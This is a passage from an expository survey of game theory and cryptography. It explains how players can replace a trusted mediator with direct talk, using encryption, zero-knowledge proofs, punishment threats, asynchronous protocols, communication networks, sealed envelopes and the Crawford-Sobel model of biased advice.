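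The ElGamal scheme allows this. Suppose the drivers calculate modulo 23. The first driver picks the secret key 6 and publishes 2⁶, which is 18. To encrypt a number m, a sender picks a random r and sends the pair 2ʳ and m × 18ʳ. If 2 stands for "yield" and r is 3, the pair is (8, 3). The second driver can multiply its two halves by 2⁴ and 18⁴, which are 16 and 4, and get (13, 12). The first driver decrypts this by computing 13⁶ = 6 and dividing 12 by 6, which gives 2, or "yield". Someone without the key would have to find which power of 2 gives 18. That is easy modulo 23, but real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, and the scheme relies on the assumption that no fast method exists for numbers that large.

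For the equal lottery in chicken, the drivers start from a public list of the three pairs of advice.

1. The first driver shuffles the pairs, encrypts all six pieces of advice separately and sends them. Suppose the shuffled order is "dare, yield", then "yield, yield", then "yield, dare", with the first driver's advice first in each pair.
2. The second driver picks a position at random, say the second. The second driver takes the encrypted advice for the first driver from that position, re-encrypts it and sends it back.
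3. The first driver decrypts it and reads "yield". Because the encryption is fresh, the first driver can't tell whether it came from the second or the third position.
4. The first driver reveals the second driver's advice in all three positions, "yield, yield, dare", and the random numbers that went into encrypting it, so that the second driver can check it.
5. The second driver looks at the second position and reads "yield". The first position also has "yield" there, and the second driver doesn't know which of the two goes with "dare".

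Each driver now thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, just as after hearing "yield" from the mediator. Listing some pairs more than once allows unequal probabilities, as in Bárány's protocol.

The first driver couldn't find out which position the second picked, even with unlimited computing power. But a second driver who broke the encryption would know the first driver's advice, and would dare whenever the first was about to yield. That would raise the second driver's average payoff from 5 to 16/3. If the chance of breaking the key is one in a billion, the expected gain is a third of a billionth.

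A driver could also break the rules. The first could fill the list with three copies of "dare, yield", and the second could send back their own encryption of "yield" in step 2. Dodis and colleagues therefore have each driver prove to the other that their messages follow the rules, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else. To prove that the list is right, the first driver can send a reshuffled and re-encrypted copy. The second driver tosses a coin to decide whether the first must decrypt the copy or show how it was made from the original. Neither answer reveals the order of the original list, and a driver who sent a false list can't give both answers. A cheat therefore passes one round at most half the time, and 40 rounds less than once in a trillion times.

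In a game, the threat of punishment can replace most of this proof. If the second driver always dares after a failed proof, the first driver gets at most 2. With a single round of the proof, cheating therefore gives the first driver at most ½ × 7 + ½ × 2 = 4.5 on average, less than the 5 from honesty. Dodis and colleagues suggest looking for such simplifications, because a protocol designer who knows what the players want can leave out protection against cheating that wouldn't benefit the cheater.

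The drivers can combine the rounds of proof and finish in five messages, but with three pairs and 40 rounds they still need about 180 re-encryptions. The theorem assumes this computation doesn't affect payoffs. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), by Halpern and Pass, sets a stricter standard, under which a protocol must remain an equilibrium in games where computing lowers a player's payoff. Even a small reduction matters. An honest opponent's proofs are always correct, so the second driver would rather skip checking them, and then the first could cheat.

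### Why stopping early doesn't pay

In step 3 the first driver learns their own advice while the second still knows nothing, so the first could stop there. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if nobody can learn their result and keep the others from learning theirs. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, explain that when all but one of the parties may cheat, which is always the situation with two parties, general protocols guarantee correct results and privacy but not fairness, unless the parties have something like sealed envelopes.

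In a game, however, the drivers still have to race after the talk breaks down. The second driver then dares, and the first driver's best response is to yield, which gives a payoff of 2.

The first driver may well be tempted to break off the talk after hearing "yield", because that advice lowers the driver's expected payoff from 5 to 4. If the only punishment for stopping were the mixed equilibrium, which gives 14/3, the driver would gain by stopping. The punishment must therefore give a player no more than the worst advice they may hear, not just less than they expected before the talk.

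Dodis and colleagues show that a punishment of this kind always exists. It holds the cheat to their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the opponent can force on them. The advised action is always a best reply to the mixture of actions the player then expects from the opponent. Following the advice therefore gives the player at least their best-reply payoff against the most harmful mixture, which is the minmax payoff. An earlier draft of the paper compared the punishment only with the average payoff, which doesn't rule out a player stopping after advice that implies a low payoff.

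In chicken, the second driver wants to carry out the punishment because it gives them a payoff of 7. They can't falsely accuse the first driver to get that payoff, because both drivers see every message and can check every proof.

The protocol can have a fixed length in chicken because the advice loses its value when the talk breaks down. "Dare" is worth 7 only if the other driver yields, and if the first driver stops early, the second dares. In the secret game, a player who had learned the secret could ignore any threat, because the secret was valuable whatever the others did.

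### Private information takes longer

Urbano and Vila (2002), in *Computational Complexity and Communication*, claimed that players with limited computing power can achieve every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game whose payoffs are rational numbers. In 2004 they extended their approach to games with private information. Abraham and colleagues argue that the length of Urbano and Vila's protocols doesn't depend on the payoffs, which can't be right in general.

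The proof uses a secret game for two players. The secret is a number from 0 to 6, which chance hides in a random line modulo 7. Each player holds one share, with check numbers that usually expose a false one. Each then names a number, with these payoffs:

- If both name the secret, each gets 1.
- If only one names it, that player gets M and the other gets 2 − M − 2δ.
- If neither names it, each gets 1 − δ.

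M measures the temptation to be the only one who knows the secret, and δ is what both players lose if the talk fails. If δ is positive, naming a random number is a punishment strategy. A mediator who checks the shares can tell both players the secret, and neither player gains by lying.

Now let the two talk without a mediator, and suppose the talk takes b rounds on average.

1. The talk ends within 2b rounds at least half the time. By then, each player's chance of naming the secret correctly is at least ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/7 = 4/7. It started at 1/7.
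2. So in some round, player 1's chance rises by at least 3/7 ÷ 2b = 3/(14b).
3. Compare player 2's chance just before that round with player 1's chance before and after it. Either player 1 ends the round ahead of player 2 by at least half the rise, or player 2 was already ahead of player 1 by that much when it began.
4. If player 1 would end up ahead, player 1 stays silent in that round and still hears player 2's message. If player 2 was already ahead, player 2 stops talking. Either way, somebody can stop with a lead of at least 3/(28b).

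Abraham and colleagues give a lead twice as large because they spread the rise over b rounds instead of 2b, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. A player who stops with a lead of d gets at least 1 − δ + (M − 1 + δ)d, whatever the other does. If δ is 0.1, M is 100 and the players tolerate gains of up to 0.1, the talk must take at least 53 rounds on average, or at least 535 if M is 1,000.

If δ is 0, the players lose nothing from failure, so they have no punishment. With M = 2, a player who stops gains at least 3/(28b). The talk then takes more than 10 rounds on average if ε is 0.01, and more than 107 if ε is 0.001. The number of rounds has to depend on the payoffs if the players have a punishment, and on both the payoffs and ε if they don't. Both results hold even if the players can use cryptography and broadcast.

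Three players with checked shares need only two rounds on average, whatever the payoffs, because two honest players can recover the secret without the third. A single honest player cannot recover it alone.

Abraham and colleagues state that protocols with these lengths exist. With a punishment, the players can hide the round that counts among dummy rounds. Without one, they can use Even, Goldreich and Lempel's method for signing contracts, in which both sides gradually become more certain of the result and the gap in certainty between them never exceeds a small limit. Halving that limit roughly doubles the length of the talk.

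The lower bound relies on private information, since each player wants to learn what the other's share reveals. It therefore rules out a fixed-length protocol that works for all two-player games with private information, but not the 2002 claim about correlated equilibria. Dodis and colleagues proved that claim up to a negligible gain. It is less clear whether Urbano and Vila's own protocol achieves it. Abraham and colleagues call their cryptographic assumptions "somewhat vague and nonstandard", and Teague's *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games* (2008) criticizes the protocol.

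### What encryption and keys do for larger groups

Abraham and colleagues showed that more than k + 3t players can use encryption alone to ε-implement a mediated equilibrium that withstands k selfish and t unpredictable players. If they also have a public-key infrastructure, more than k + t players are enough. With one selfish and one unpredictable player, this means at least five players without the infrastructure and at least three with it.

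Encryption removes the need for an honest majority. Secret sharing stops protecting a value once the cheaters hold enough shares, but a single honest player can keep an encrypted value secret from everyone else. "Assuming cryptography" here means that the players can carry out oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of several messages and learns nothing about the rest, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver got. Oblivious transfer lets the players compute whatever the mediator would have computed from their types.

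But encryption doesn't show whether a player has told everyone the same thing. Suppose one of four players, the announcer, must tell the other three a bit. If only one of the other players cheats, the honest ones must still name the announcer's bit. If two players cheat, the honest ones may decline to name a bit, but they must not name different bits.

Say the announcer and a helper both cheat. They tell A that the bit is 0 and B that it is 1. A then hears 0 from the announcer, 0 from the helper and 1 from B. This is also what A would hear if B were the only liar, so A must name 0. By the same reasoning B must name 1, and the two disagree.

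If keys are set up in advance, the announcer has to sign the bit. If the announcer sends A and B different bits, they can show each other the signed messages, which prove that the announcer lied. The four players can't just exchange keys at the start of the talk, because a cheating player could give A one key and B another.

A fifth player, C, makes this unnecessary. At least two of A, B and C hear the same bit from the announcer. If the third hears a different bit, two others contradict the announcer. One liar among the others couldn't explain this, so the third player passes, and no two honest players name different bits. Abraham and colleagues say that more than k + 3t players can in essence create the key infrastructure themselves.

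A punishment strategy doesn't replace the keys. According to Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), k + 3t or fewer players can't in general ε-implement a mediator with encryption alone, even if they can threaten a punishment. When there are enough players, or they have the keys, a punishment makes the length of the talk independent of ε. The length is independent of the payoffs only when honest players outnumber the others, that is, when n > 2k + 2t.

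### Would the players carry out their threats?

Dodis and colleagues prove in the full version of their paper that many correlated equilibria can survive subgame perfection, a stricter test than Nash equilibrium that requires players to act optimally after every possible sequence of messages. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen object that this test doesn't suit encrypted protocols. The best move after any particular encrypted message uses the message's content, and some short program always has the right answer built in. So no practical strategy is best after every message.

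Gradwohl and his co-authors show that requiring good play only on average is too weak. They add a special message, 0, to the game with f(x). If both players send 0, each gets 2. If only one does, each gets −2. Otherwise the old payoffs apply. Suppose both plan to pick at random among the other messages. Player 1 then expects almost 1 and player 2 almost −1, and neither gains by changing their own plan alone. But if player 1 sent 0, player 2 would want to answer with 0, and both would get 2. Player 2's plan to answer 0 with something else is therefore an empty threat. Requiring player 2 to play well on average over the messages player 1 is supposed to send doesn't rule out this threat, because 0 isn't one of those messages.

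Their alternative, threat-free Nash equilibrium, rules out empty threats directly. A player faces an empty threat if they would gain by deviating when the other player responds out of self-interest. The analyst applies the same test to every later move, working backward from the end of the game. Player 2 isn't playing optimally if they fail to reverse f(x), but the failure helps player 1, so it isn't a threat. For each key length, the definition also excludes programs that break the encryption too often. Every practical program fails to do so once the keys are long enough, so none is excluded permanently.

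Gradwohl and his co-authors then describe a threat-free protocol for choosing between Nash equilibria, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. The first player picks a random bit and sends it in locked form. The second can't read it, and the first can't change it.
2. The second player announces a bit.
3. The first player unlocks theirs. If the bits match, they play one equilibrium, and if not, the other.

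If a player refuses to continue, both play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player. In chicken, this equilibrium gives the player who refused a payoff of 2, and the other player is willing to play it. Using more bits allows other probabilities.

The proof covers mixtures of Nash equilibria that no other such mixture improves on for both players. Without this condition, the first player might deviate to tempt the second into something both prefer. In chicken, these mixtures give the two drivers at most 28/3 in total, compared with 10 from the equal lottery. Drivers who can speak simultaneously can reach these mixtures without cryptography, using a jointly controlled lottery, so the encryption here only lets the players speak in turn. Gradwohl and his co-authors leave open whether threat-free protocols can achieve more of the correlated equilibria that make a mediator useful.

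## What if messages are delayed or some players cannot talk directly?

Nearly all the protocols so far assume that messages arrive on time and that every pair of players has a private channel. In practice, messages can be late, and people can often reach one another only through somebody else. Both conditions make cheating easier, because a player who sends nothing can claim the message was delayed, and a go-between can change the messages they pass on.

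### When silence could be delay

In an asynchronous system, every message arrives eventually, but nobody knows when. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives the example of an online auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, a seller who sees them before the auction closes can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 60. If all bids arrived at once, the seller would have to choose the fake bid without seeing the real ones.

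*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2019) models delay with a scheduler, an imaginary opponent who decides which player moves next and which messages that player has received by then. The scheduler must eventually deliver every message. Because nobody can put reliable probabilities on delays, the paper requires an ex post equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating, whatever the scheduler does.

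Each player's expected payoff must then be the same under every scheduler. A player can signal to the scheduler, for instance by sending themselves an agreed number of empty messages. If some pattern of delays were better for the player, they would gain by sending the signal to a scheduler that responds with that pattern.

When messages can be delayed, the mediator can't wait for every report either, because a cheating player may never send one. It has to act after hearing from n − k − t players, and may leave out an honest player whose report is slow. Cheap talk therefore only has to match what a mediator could do under delay. It implements the mediator's plan if the schedulers can bring about the same set of probability distributions over outcomes with talk as with the mediator.

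### Why one cheat now takes five players

If the others punish a silent player, they may be punishing an honest one whose message is late, but if they wait, a cheat can stall the protocol forever. A protocol without punishment therefore has to continue when up to k players are silent, which raises the requirement from n > 3k to n > 4k.

In the earlier example, a dealer hides the number 3 in the shares 5, 0, 2 and 4. Suppose the dealer is player 3, who cheats by never sending player 4 a share. Players 1 and 2 can't wait for player 4 to confirm, since player 4 might be a cheat who will never answer. Later, player 3 reports 6 instead of 2. Each pair of the reports 5, 0 and 6 gives a different secret, just as with three players, and player 4 has no share to show which report is false. With a fifth player, at least three honest players hold shares, which is enough to expose the false report.

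In general, players can wait for only n − k confirmations, and k of these may come from cheaters, so only n − 2k honest players are certain to hold shares. Correcting k lies requires 2k + 1 true shares, so n must be at least 4k + 1. If t unpredictable players may also take part, the condition becomes n > 4k + 4t. If players hold paranoid beliefs, the protocol for n > 4k is also a sequential equilibrium.

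Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that for every number of players n from k + t + 2 to 4k + 4t, some robust equilibrium with a mediator cannot be achieved by cheap talk. The proof starts with four players who each hold 0 or 1 and want to learn which number the majority holds, without learning anything else. A tie counts as 1, and at most one player cheats. Suppose a protocol achieves this, and the scheduler delays player 4 until the others have finished.

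1. If players 1, 2 and 3 hold 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 1. If they hold 1, 1 and 1, it is also 1. Player 1 mustn't be able to tell these cases apart, so any conversation that players 1 and 2 can have in the first case is also possible in the second.
2. Player 2 mustn't be able to tell 1, 1, 1 from 0, 1, 1, so the same conversation is possible there too.
3. Now suppose everybody holds 0 and player 3 cheats. Player 3 talks to player 1 as if the numbers were 0, 1, 1, and to player 2 as if they were 1, 0, 1.
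4. The conversation between players 1 and 2 fits both stories. With some positive probability, each of them therefore sees a perfectly normal run and answers 1.

A single liar could never make 1 the majority when the others all hold 0, so the protocol fails.

Geffner and Halpern then need a game in which replacing the mediator would require such a protocol. Their game rewards the right answer, and it also rewards a deviator who learns something that should have stayed secret. The second reward is needed because the players could otherwise compute the answer correctly and then announce all their numbers. For groups of at most 3k + 3t players, Geffner and Halpern instead use Lamport's result on weak Byzantine agreement.

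### Talk that never ends

A player who waits for a message that never comes may never act. Since payoffs depend on everyone's action, the model has to specify what happens then. Abraham and colleagues consider two rules:

- **A default move.** The game itself assigns an action to any player who never chooses one.
- **A will.** Each player decides in advance what an executor should do if the talk never ends. Aumann and Hart treated endless conversations in this way.

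Abraham and colleagues think a will makes sense if somebody can carry it out. They prefer the default move for problems like Byzantine agreement, where a player shouldn't get another chance to decide if a cheat has stopped them from doing so.

Without a punishment strategy, the rule for stalled players hardly matters, because the protocols stall with probability zero or a negligible probability. With one, the rule can matter a great deal, because a default move deters cheating only if it is a punishment. In chicken, if the default for a stalled driver is to yield, a driver who goes silent and then dares gets 7. If the other driver's will is to dare, the silent driver gets at most 2.

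Wills make it possible to punish silence because they take effect only if a message never arrives, and in this model every message that is sent eventually arrives. But no executor can observe that a conversation has lasted forever. An executor who steps in after a month is enforcing a deadline, and may punish a player whose message takes five weeks.

The threat also requires honest players to stall together. If some have already acted on their advice, too few may be left to carry out the punishment. Abraham and colleagues therefore have each player announce "OK" when ready to finish and wait for OKs from 3(k + t) + 1 players. At least 2(k + t) + 1 of them are honest, and the protocol ensures that all honest players can then finish, so either all honest players finish or none do.

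This explains the requirement n > 3k + 4t for an exact implementation with a punishment. Unpredictable players don't fear punishment, so to keep them from causing a stall by themselves, the other n − t players must be able to supply all the OKs. With one selfish player and no unpredictable ones, four players are enough, and all four have to say OK.

As in the table for messages that arrive on time, the last two columns give the minimum number of players.

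| Number of players n | What the players also need | What they achieve | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 4k + 4t | Nothing | Exact implementation, payoffs need not be known | 5 | 9 |
| n > 3k + 4t | A (k+t)-punishment strategy in their wills, and known payoffs | Exact implementation | 4 | 8 |
| n > 3k + 3t | A limit on how large payoffs can be | ε-implementation | 4 | 7 |
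| n > 2k + 3t | A (2k+2t)-punishment strategy in their wills, and known payoffs | ε-implementation | 3 | 6 |

The last row needs a stronger punishment because the smaller group can't guarantee that honest players all stall together. Up to k + t honest players may already have acted, so the punishment has to work without them and without the k + t deviators. Chicken with the friend has no such punishment, because if one driver cheats and the other has already finished, only the friend is left, and the friend can't lower anyone's payoff.

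Only the first row has a matching lower bound from Geffner and Halpern. In 2021 they still listed the bound for n > 3k + 4t as an open problem.

### When players would rather be punished

As with the encrypted list in chicken, a punishment that is worse than the equilibrium on average may still be better than what a player has just learned to expect. Abraham and colleagues show how this can make players stall, using a game in which each player chooses 0, 1 or "quit". With seven players and coalitions of up to two, the payoffs are the same for everyone:

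- If at least three players quit, everybody gets 1.1.
- If at most two quit and all the others choose 0, everybody gets 1.
- If at most two quit and all the others choose 1, everybody gets 2.
- Otherwise everybody gets 0.

The mediator secretly tosses two fair coins, a and b, each 0 or 1. It first tells each player i whether a + b × i is even or odd, then tells everyone to play b. Obeying gives 1 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. Quitting is a punishment strategy because if five players quit, everybody gets 1.1 whatever the other two do.

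No player can learn anything about b from their first message alone. But player 1 has heard whether a + b is even, and player 2 has heard whether a + 2b is even, which depends only on a, so together they can work out b. With a mediator this doesn't help them, because the second message comes anyway and the other five play b.

Without the mediator, the allies can stop talking when they find that b is 0. The others then wait forever, so the move in their wills, which is to quit, takes effect, and everybody gets 1.1 instead of 1. If b is 1, the allies carry on and get 2. Stalling therefore raises their average payoff from 1.5 to ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 2 = 1.55.

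A harsher threat would deter them. If the other five choose 0 or 1 at random, they all match only one time in 16, and the allies' expected payoff is at most 3/32, or about 0.09. In general, a punishment has to be worse than continuing, whatever the players may know while they can still stall the talk.

Abraham and colleagues' general remedy changes the mediator instead of the threat. The new mediator collects the types, privately works out what would have happened in the original game, and sends each player essentially only an action, so talk that imitates this mediator gives the allies no early hint.

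The order of the last steps still matters. As Abraham and colleagues describe the protocol, players send their OKs after working out their advice. In this game the allies could read "play 0" and then withhold their OKs, leaving the others stuck, because seven players need seven OKs. The players can prevent this by sending their OKs once they hold shares of all the advice but before anyone opens any of it. The five honest players then have enough shares to open everything without the allies.

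### Passing secrets through other people

If two players have no direct link, their messages pass through people who may read or change them. *Mechanism design and communication networks* (Renou and Tomala, 2012) studies this problem for a designer who collects private information and then chooses an outcome by a fixed rule. Some players can reach the designer only through others.

In their simplest example, the designer wants to choose a or b, whichever player 2 prefers. The others think there is a 1/3 probability that player 2 prefers a. Player 1 always wants a, and player 3 always wants b. Player 2 can send messages only to player 1, who can pass them on to the designer. Player 3 can send messages to player 2 and to the designer.

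1. Player 3 picks a random number between 0 and 1 as a key, say 0.7, and sends it to player 2 and the designer.
2. Player 2 picks a random number below 1/3 to indicate a, or above 1/3 to indicate b. Suppose it is 0.2.
3. Player 2 adds the key, drops any whole number from the sum, and sends the result, 0.9, to player 1.
4. Player 1 forwards 0.9. The designer subtracts 0.7, gets 0.2, and chooses a.

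Player 1 learns nothing, because without the key every number is equally likely. Forging the message doesn't help either, because whatever player 1 sends, the designer ends up with a random number and chooses *a* with probability 1/3, the same probability player 1 expects from being honest.

This works only if player 1 shares the designer's estimate and doesn't care about player 2's type. If player 1 instead always wants the opposite of what player 2 wants, honest forwarding never gives player 1 the preferred outcome, while a forged message does so with probability 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9.

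Renou and Tomala handle such cases with a punishment, an outcome that is worse for everybody than any other. Player 3 now sends, say, 100 keys. Player 2 secretly picks one, uses it to encode the type, and sends player 1 the full list with the coded type in that key's place. Player 1 forwards the list to the designer, who compares it with the original keys. If they differ in exactly one place, the designer decodes the type. Otherwise, the designer chooses the worst outcome. A go-between who changes one entry avoids the punishment only if that entry is the coded one, which happens one time in a hundred.

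Unless a player has a direct link to the designer, both methods need two separate routes between them. If everything player 2 sends had to pass through player 1, who always wants a, player 1 would never forward a message that leads to b. The second route may include links that run the wrong way, like the one from player 3 to player 2, which brings player 2 a key. Renou and Tomala prove that two such routes, at least one of which can carry messages all the way to the designer, are necessary and sufficient when there is a worst outcome or the assumptions of the first example hold. If each player without a direct link has two routes that can carry messages and a third that may include links running the wrong way, the designer needs neither a worst outcome nor those assumptions.

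The players who relay messages to a mediator might also change the advice it sends back. *Incentives and the structure of communication* (Rivera, 2018) identifies exactly which networks still allow every communication equilibrium when messages to and from the mediator pass through players.

### Finding the culprit on a network

In repeated games, the problem may be discovering who misbehaved. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, considers players whose payoffs depend only on their own actions and their neighbours'. Players see their own payoffs but not anyone else's actions, and any deviation changes the payoffs of all the deviator's neighbours. Everyone can send messages to everyone else, including public messages whose recipients know who else received them.

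Suppose player 1 can tell from its payoff that one of its neighbours, player 2 or player 3, deviated. Player 4 is a neighbour of player 2 but not of player 3. If player 4's payoff changed too, player 2 deviated, and otherwise player 3 did. Player 4 might lie, so the strategies also require deviators to confess. A deviator who expects player 4 to tell the truth gains nothing by denying the deviation, and if player 4 does lie, player 1 still learns from the confession who deviated.

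Laclau proves that patient players can sustain every feasible payoff above their minmax levels, whatever the payoff functions, if and only if every pair of players has a witness, meaning a third player who is a neighbour of exactly one of them. If a pair has no witness, it is impossible to deter both suspects under some payoff functions, because punishing one rewards the other. Every pair has a witness in a circle of five, but opposite players in a circle of four have the same neighbours, so they have no witness and neither can be cleared.

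If a player has only one neighbour, and that neighbour reports that the player deviated, the rest of the group can't tell whether the report is true, but they can punish both without knowing. The two players hold each other to their minmax payoffs, and the accuser's other neighbours join in against the accuser.

More connections don't always help. If all players are neighbours, every deviation affects everyone else, so nobody can serve as a witness. Laclau applies this to a team in which each member's pay depends on the output of certain colleagues. If everyone's pay depends on everyone's effort, the members may see that somebody is shirking but be unable to tell who.

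## What is lost when direct talk replaces a mediator?

Even when direct talk reproduces the mediator's plan exactly, it can leave the players in a different position because they can now talk to one another. With too few players or channels, direct talk can't reproduce the plan at all, and economists have worked out how much the players lose in some of these cases.

### What else talk makes possible

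Implementation requires only that one equilibrium of the cheap-talk game produce the mediator's outcome, and talk usually adds equilibria with other outcomes. Suppose the two drivers in chicken can't talk and a mediator always runs the equal lottery. They can follow the advice, or ignore it and play a Nash equilibrium. They can't use the advice as a coin toss to decide who yields, because a driver who hears "yield" doesn't know what the other heard. Once they can talk, they can toss a coin. With two other people to help them, they can also switch to the plan that gives each driver 5.25.

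A single message between players can add an equilibrium. *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*, by Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski, gives an example in which two players each send a mediator one report, and the reports decide the outcome. Player 1 is of type A or B with equal probability. If the type is A, both get 2 when player 1 reports "up" and player 2 reports "left". If it is B, both get 1 when player 1 reports "down" and player 2 reports "right". Any other reports give both 0. Player 2 doesn't know the type, so in the best equilibrium player 2 reports "left" and both expect 1. If player 1 can first tell player 2 the type, there is also an equilibrium in which both expect 1.5.

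Both players welcome this equilibrium, but the rules may be meant to benefit someone else. Bidders who can talk before an auction can work out who values the item most and let that bidder win at a low price, which hurts the seller.

Direct talk also lets allies signal to each other. In the earlier game in which players 3 and 4 could name player 1's type for a prize, one private message raised the allies' average payoff from 1 to 3. Banning such messages doesn't prevent signalling, because protocols that protect secrets need random messages, and a sender can hide a signal in a choice that should have been random. For example, the dealer who hides the number 3 in a line modulo 7 can give player 1 any share from 0 to 6 by choosing the slope, and the two can agree in advance what each number means. The four shares still lie on a line, so no check exposes the signal.

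Players who rely on punishment also need to know one another's payoffs. In the game with the PUNISH action, the mediator's plan was the same for all stakes, but three players talking directly had to adjust their protocol to them.

Finally, the players must trust something other than the mediator. Abraham and colleagues accept that their protocols move trust to private lines and, for small groups, to a key infrastructure. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the players would have to trust the mediator to do. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2010) write in *Perfect Implementation* that the mediator must, among other things, calculate correctly, work where nobody can look in, use a computer without viruses, erase every trace and keep the players' secrets for life.

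### Matching every equilibrium with envelopes

*Perfect Implementation* sets a stricter goal than reproducing one equilibrium. Players should have exactly the same strategies as with the mediator, so that every equilibrium carries over in both directions. No group of players should learn more than it would with the mediator or gain new power.

The paper's main example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the auctioneer opens the bids in private, a winner who bid $1,000 and has to pay $999 can't tell whether anyone really bid $999. If the auctioneer opens them in public, everyone learns what each bidder was willing to pay, and bidders who dislike this may not bid honestly.

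In the solution, the auctioneer does everything in public but handles closed envelopes. The only special tool is a ballot box, a machine like those used in bingo, which shuffles the envelopes so nobody knows their new order. An example with three envelopes shows how to calculate with numbers that nobody sees. Suppose the envelopes hold 2, 3 and 1, in that order, and the aim is to record each number's position. The number 1 is third, 2 is first and 3 is second, so the answer is 3, 1, 2.

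1. The auctioneer openly seals the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in three new envelopes and places them next to the first three, in order.
2. The auctioneer puts each pair into a larger envelope, and the ballot box shuffles the three larger envelopes. Suppose the second pair comes out first, then the first pair, then the third.
3. The auctioneer unpacks the pairs and opens only the envelopes from the original row. Everyone sees 3, 2, 1. Because the shuffle was random, every order was equally likely, so this reveals nothing.
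4. The auctioneer rearranges the envelopes that are still closed, so that the partner of 1 comes first, the partner of 2 second and the partner of 3 third. They now hold 3, 1, 2.

The real construction uses rows of five envelopes, with one order standing for 0 and another for 1. Similar steps can compute a logical "and". The auctioneer applies two hidden rearrangements in turn, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either rearrangement changes nothing, everything cancels and the result stands for 0. If both change the order, suitably chosen rearrangements leave the envelopes in a different order, which stands for 1. Any finite calculation consists of such small operations, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to its length. A simpler method would prepare one envelope for every combination of reports, but two reports of 150 binary digits each would require 2³⁰⁰ envelopes,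 more than there are particles in the universe.

The players hand in their envelopes at the start and do nothing afterwards, so they cannot signal or react to one another. The earlier paper has no auctioneer, and the players handle the envelopes themselves. Only one move is allowed at each turn. Anyone who makes a different move pays a fixed fine, and the game ends with a preset outcome. Nobody learns anything until the last step, when all players swap envelopes simultaneously, so quitting early brings no advantage.

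These results cover settings such as auctions, where the reports determine the outcome and nobody chooses an action afterwards. Drivers who received their advice this way could still ignore it.

Envelopes and ballot boxes are also much stronger than talk. Nobody chooses how a ballot box shuffles, but when players talk, somebody has to choose each random number and may use it to send a signal. Encryption can hide a message as an envelope does, but the sender picks the random digits in an encrypted message, while paper envelopes all look alike. According to Abraham and colleagues, players can't build these devices from ordinary communication, even with the usual cryptographic assumptions. Players who use envelopes have to sit in one room to make sure that nobody opens one early.

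### How much an adviser's bias costs

A model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982 shows exactly how much is lost when direct talk does worse than a mediator. An expert knows a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A decision-maker who doesn't know θ picks a number y and loses (y − θ)². The expert loses (y − θ − b)², so they always want y to be higher than θ by the bias b. With a bias of 0.2, the expected losses are as follows.

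| Communication | Decision-maker's expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.083 |
| One message from the expert | 0.061 |
| Two rounds of talk with a lottery | about 0.057 |
| Best mediator | 0.053 |

The expert's expected loss is always 0.04 higher than the decision-maker's, so both prefer the mediator. The mediator's advice isn't binding, though, and a decision-maker who could commit in advance to accept whatever the expert wants up to 0.8 would lose only 0.029.

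Without communication, the decision-maker picks ½ and loses 1/12 on average. With direct talk, the expert can only indicate a range in which θ lies. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the decision-maker's loss when the expert has j different messages:

1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3, which is possible if b < 1/(2j(j − 1)).

Two messages require a bias below 1/4, and three require a bias below 1/12. With a bias of 0.2, the expert therefore has two messages, "below 0.1" and "above 0.1", and the decision-maker answers with 0.05 or 0.55. An expert whose number is 0.1 wants 0.3, which is halfway between those answers. The loss is 1/48 + 0.04, or about 0.061.

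Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the best mediator reduces the loss to b(1 − b)/3. With a bias of 0.2, one of the best plans is for the expert to tell the mediator whether θ is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the mediator recommends 0.2. If it is above, the mediator recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16.

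### Why the mediator's noise helps

The mediator deliberately gives wrong advice one time in 16 when θ is above 0.2. If the mediator always passed on the report correctly, the decision-maker would choose 0.1 after hearing "below 0.2" and 0.6 after hearing "above 0.2". An expert whose number is just under 0.2 wants almost 0.4, which is closer to 0.6, and would exaggerate. With the occasional wrong advice, the decision-maker knows that θ may be above 0.2 even after a low recommendation, and so chooses 0.2 instead of 0.1. The expert then has no reason to exaggerate. The decision-maker is sometimes misled but learns more on average, because the boundary between honest reports moves from 0.1 to 0.2.

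The expert can't add this noise alone, because an expert whose number is above 0.2 prefers 0.6 to 0.2 and would never say "below" on purpose. A mediator who only relayed or censored the reports would be useless, since the expert could do that without help.

The lowest possible loss follows from requiring that reports be honest and advice be obeyed. Let D be the decision-maker's expected loss and L₀ the loss of an expert whose number is 0.

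1. The decision-maker always picks the average of what θ could still be. This implies D = 1/3 − A, where 1/3 is the average of θ² and A is the average of y × θ.
2. The expert's report is already the best one available. So when θ rises slightly, the expert's loss changes only because the target moves, at the rate 2(θ + b − ȳ), where ȳ is the average decision at θ. Adding up these changes from 0 and averaging over all values of θ gives an expected loss of L₀ + 2A + b − 2/3.
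3. The expert's expected loss also equals D + b².

Combining the three gives D = (b(1 − b) + L₀)/3, so for a given b, D depends only on L₀, the expert's loss when θ is 0. That expert wants 0.2. Without communication the expert gets ½, a loss of 0.09, and with one message gets 0.05, a loss of 0.0225. The mediator's plan gives exactly 0.2, a loss of 0. Since L₀ can't be negative, no mediator can do better.

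### What longer conversations recover

In 2004, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that two rounds of talk can improve on one message, even though only the expert knows anything. Goltsman and colleagues describe the construction. With a bias of 0.1, it works like this:

1. The expert says whether θ is below or above 0.2. At the same moment, both take part in a jointly controlled lottery.
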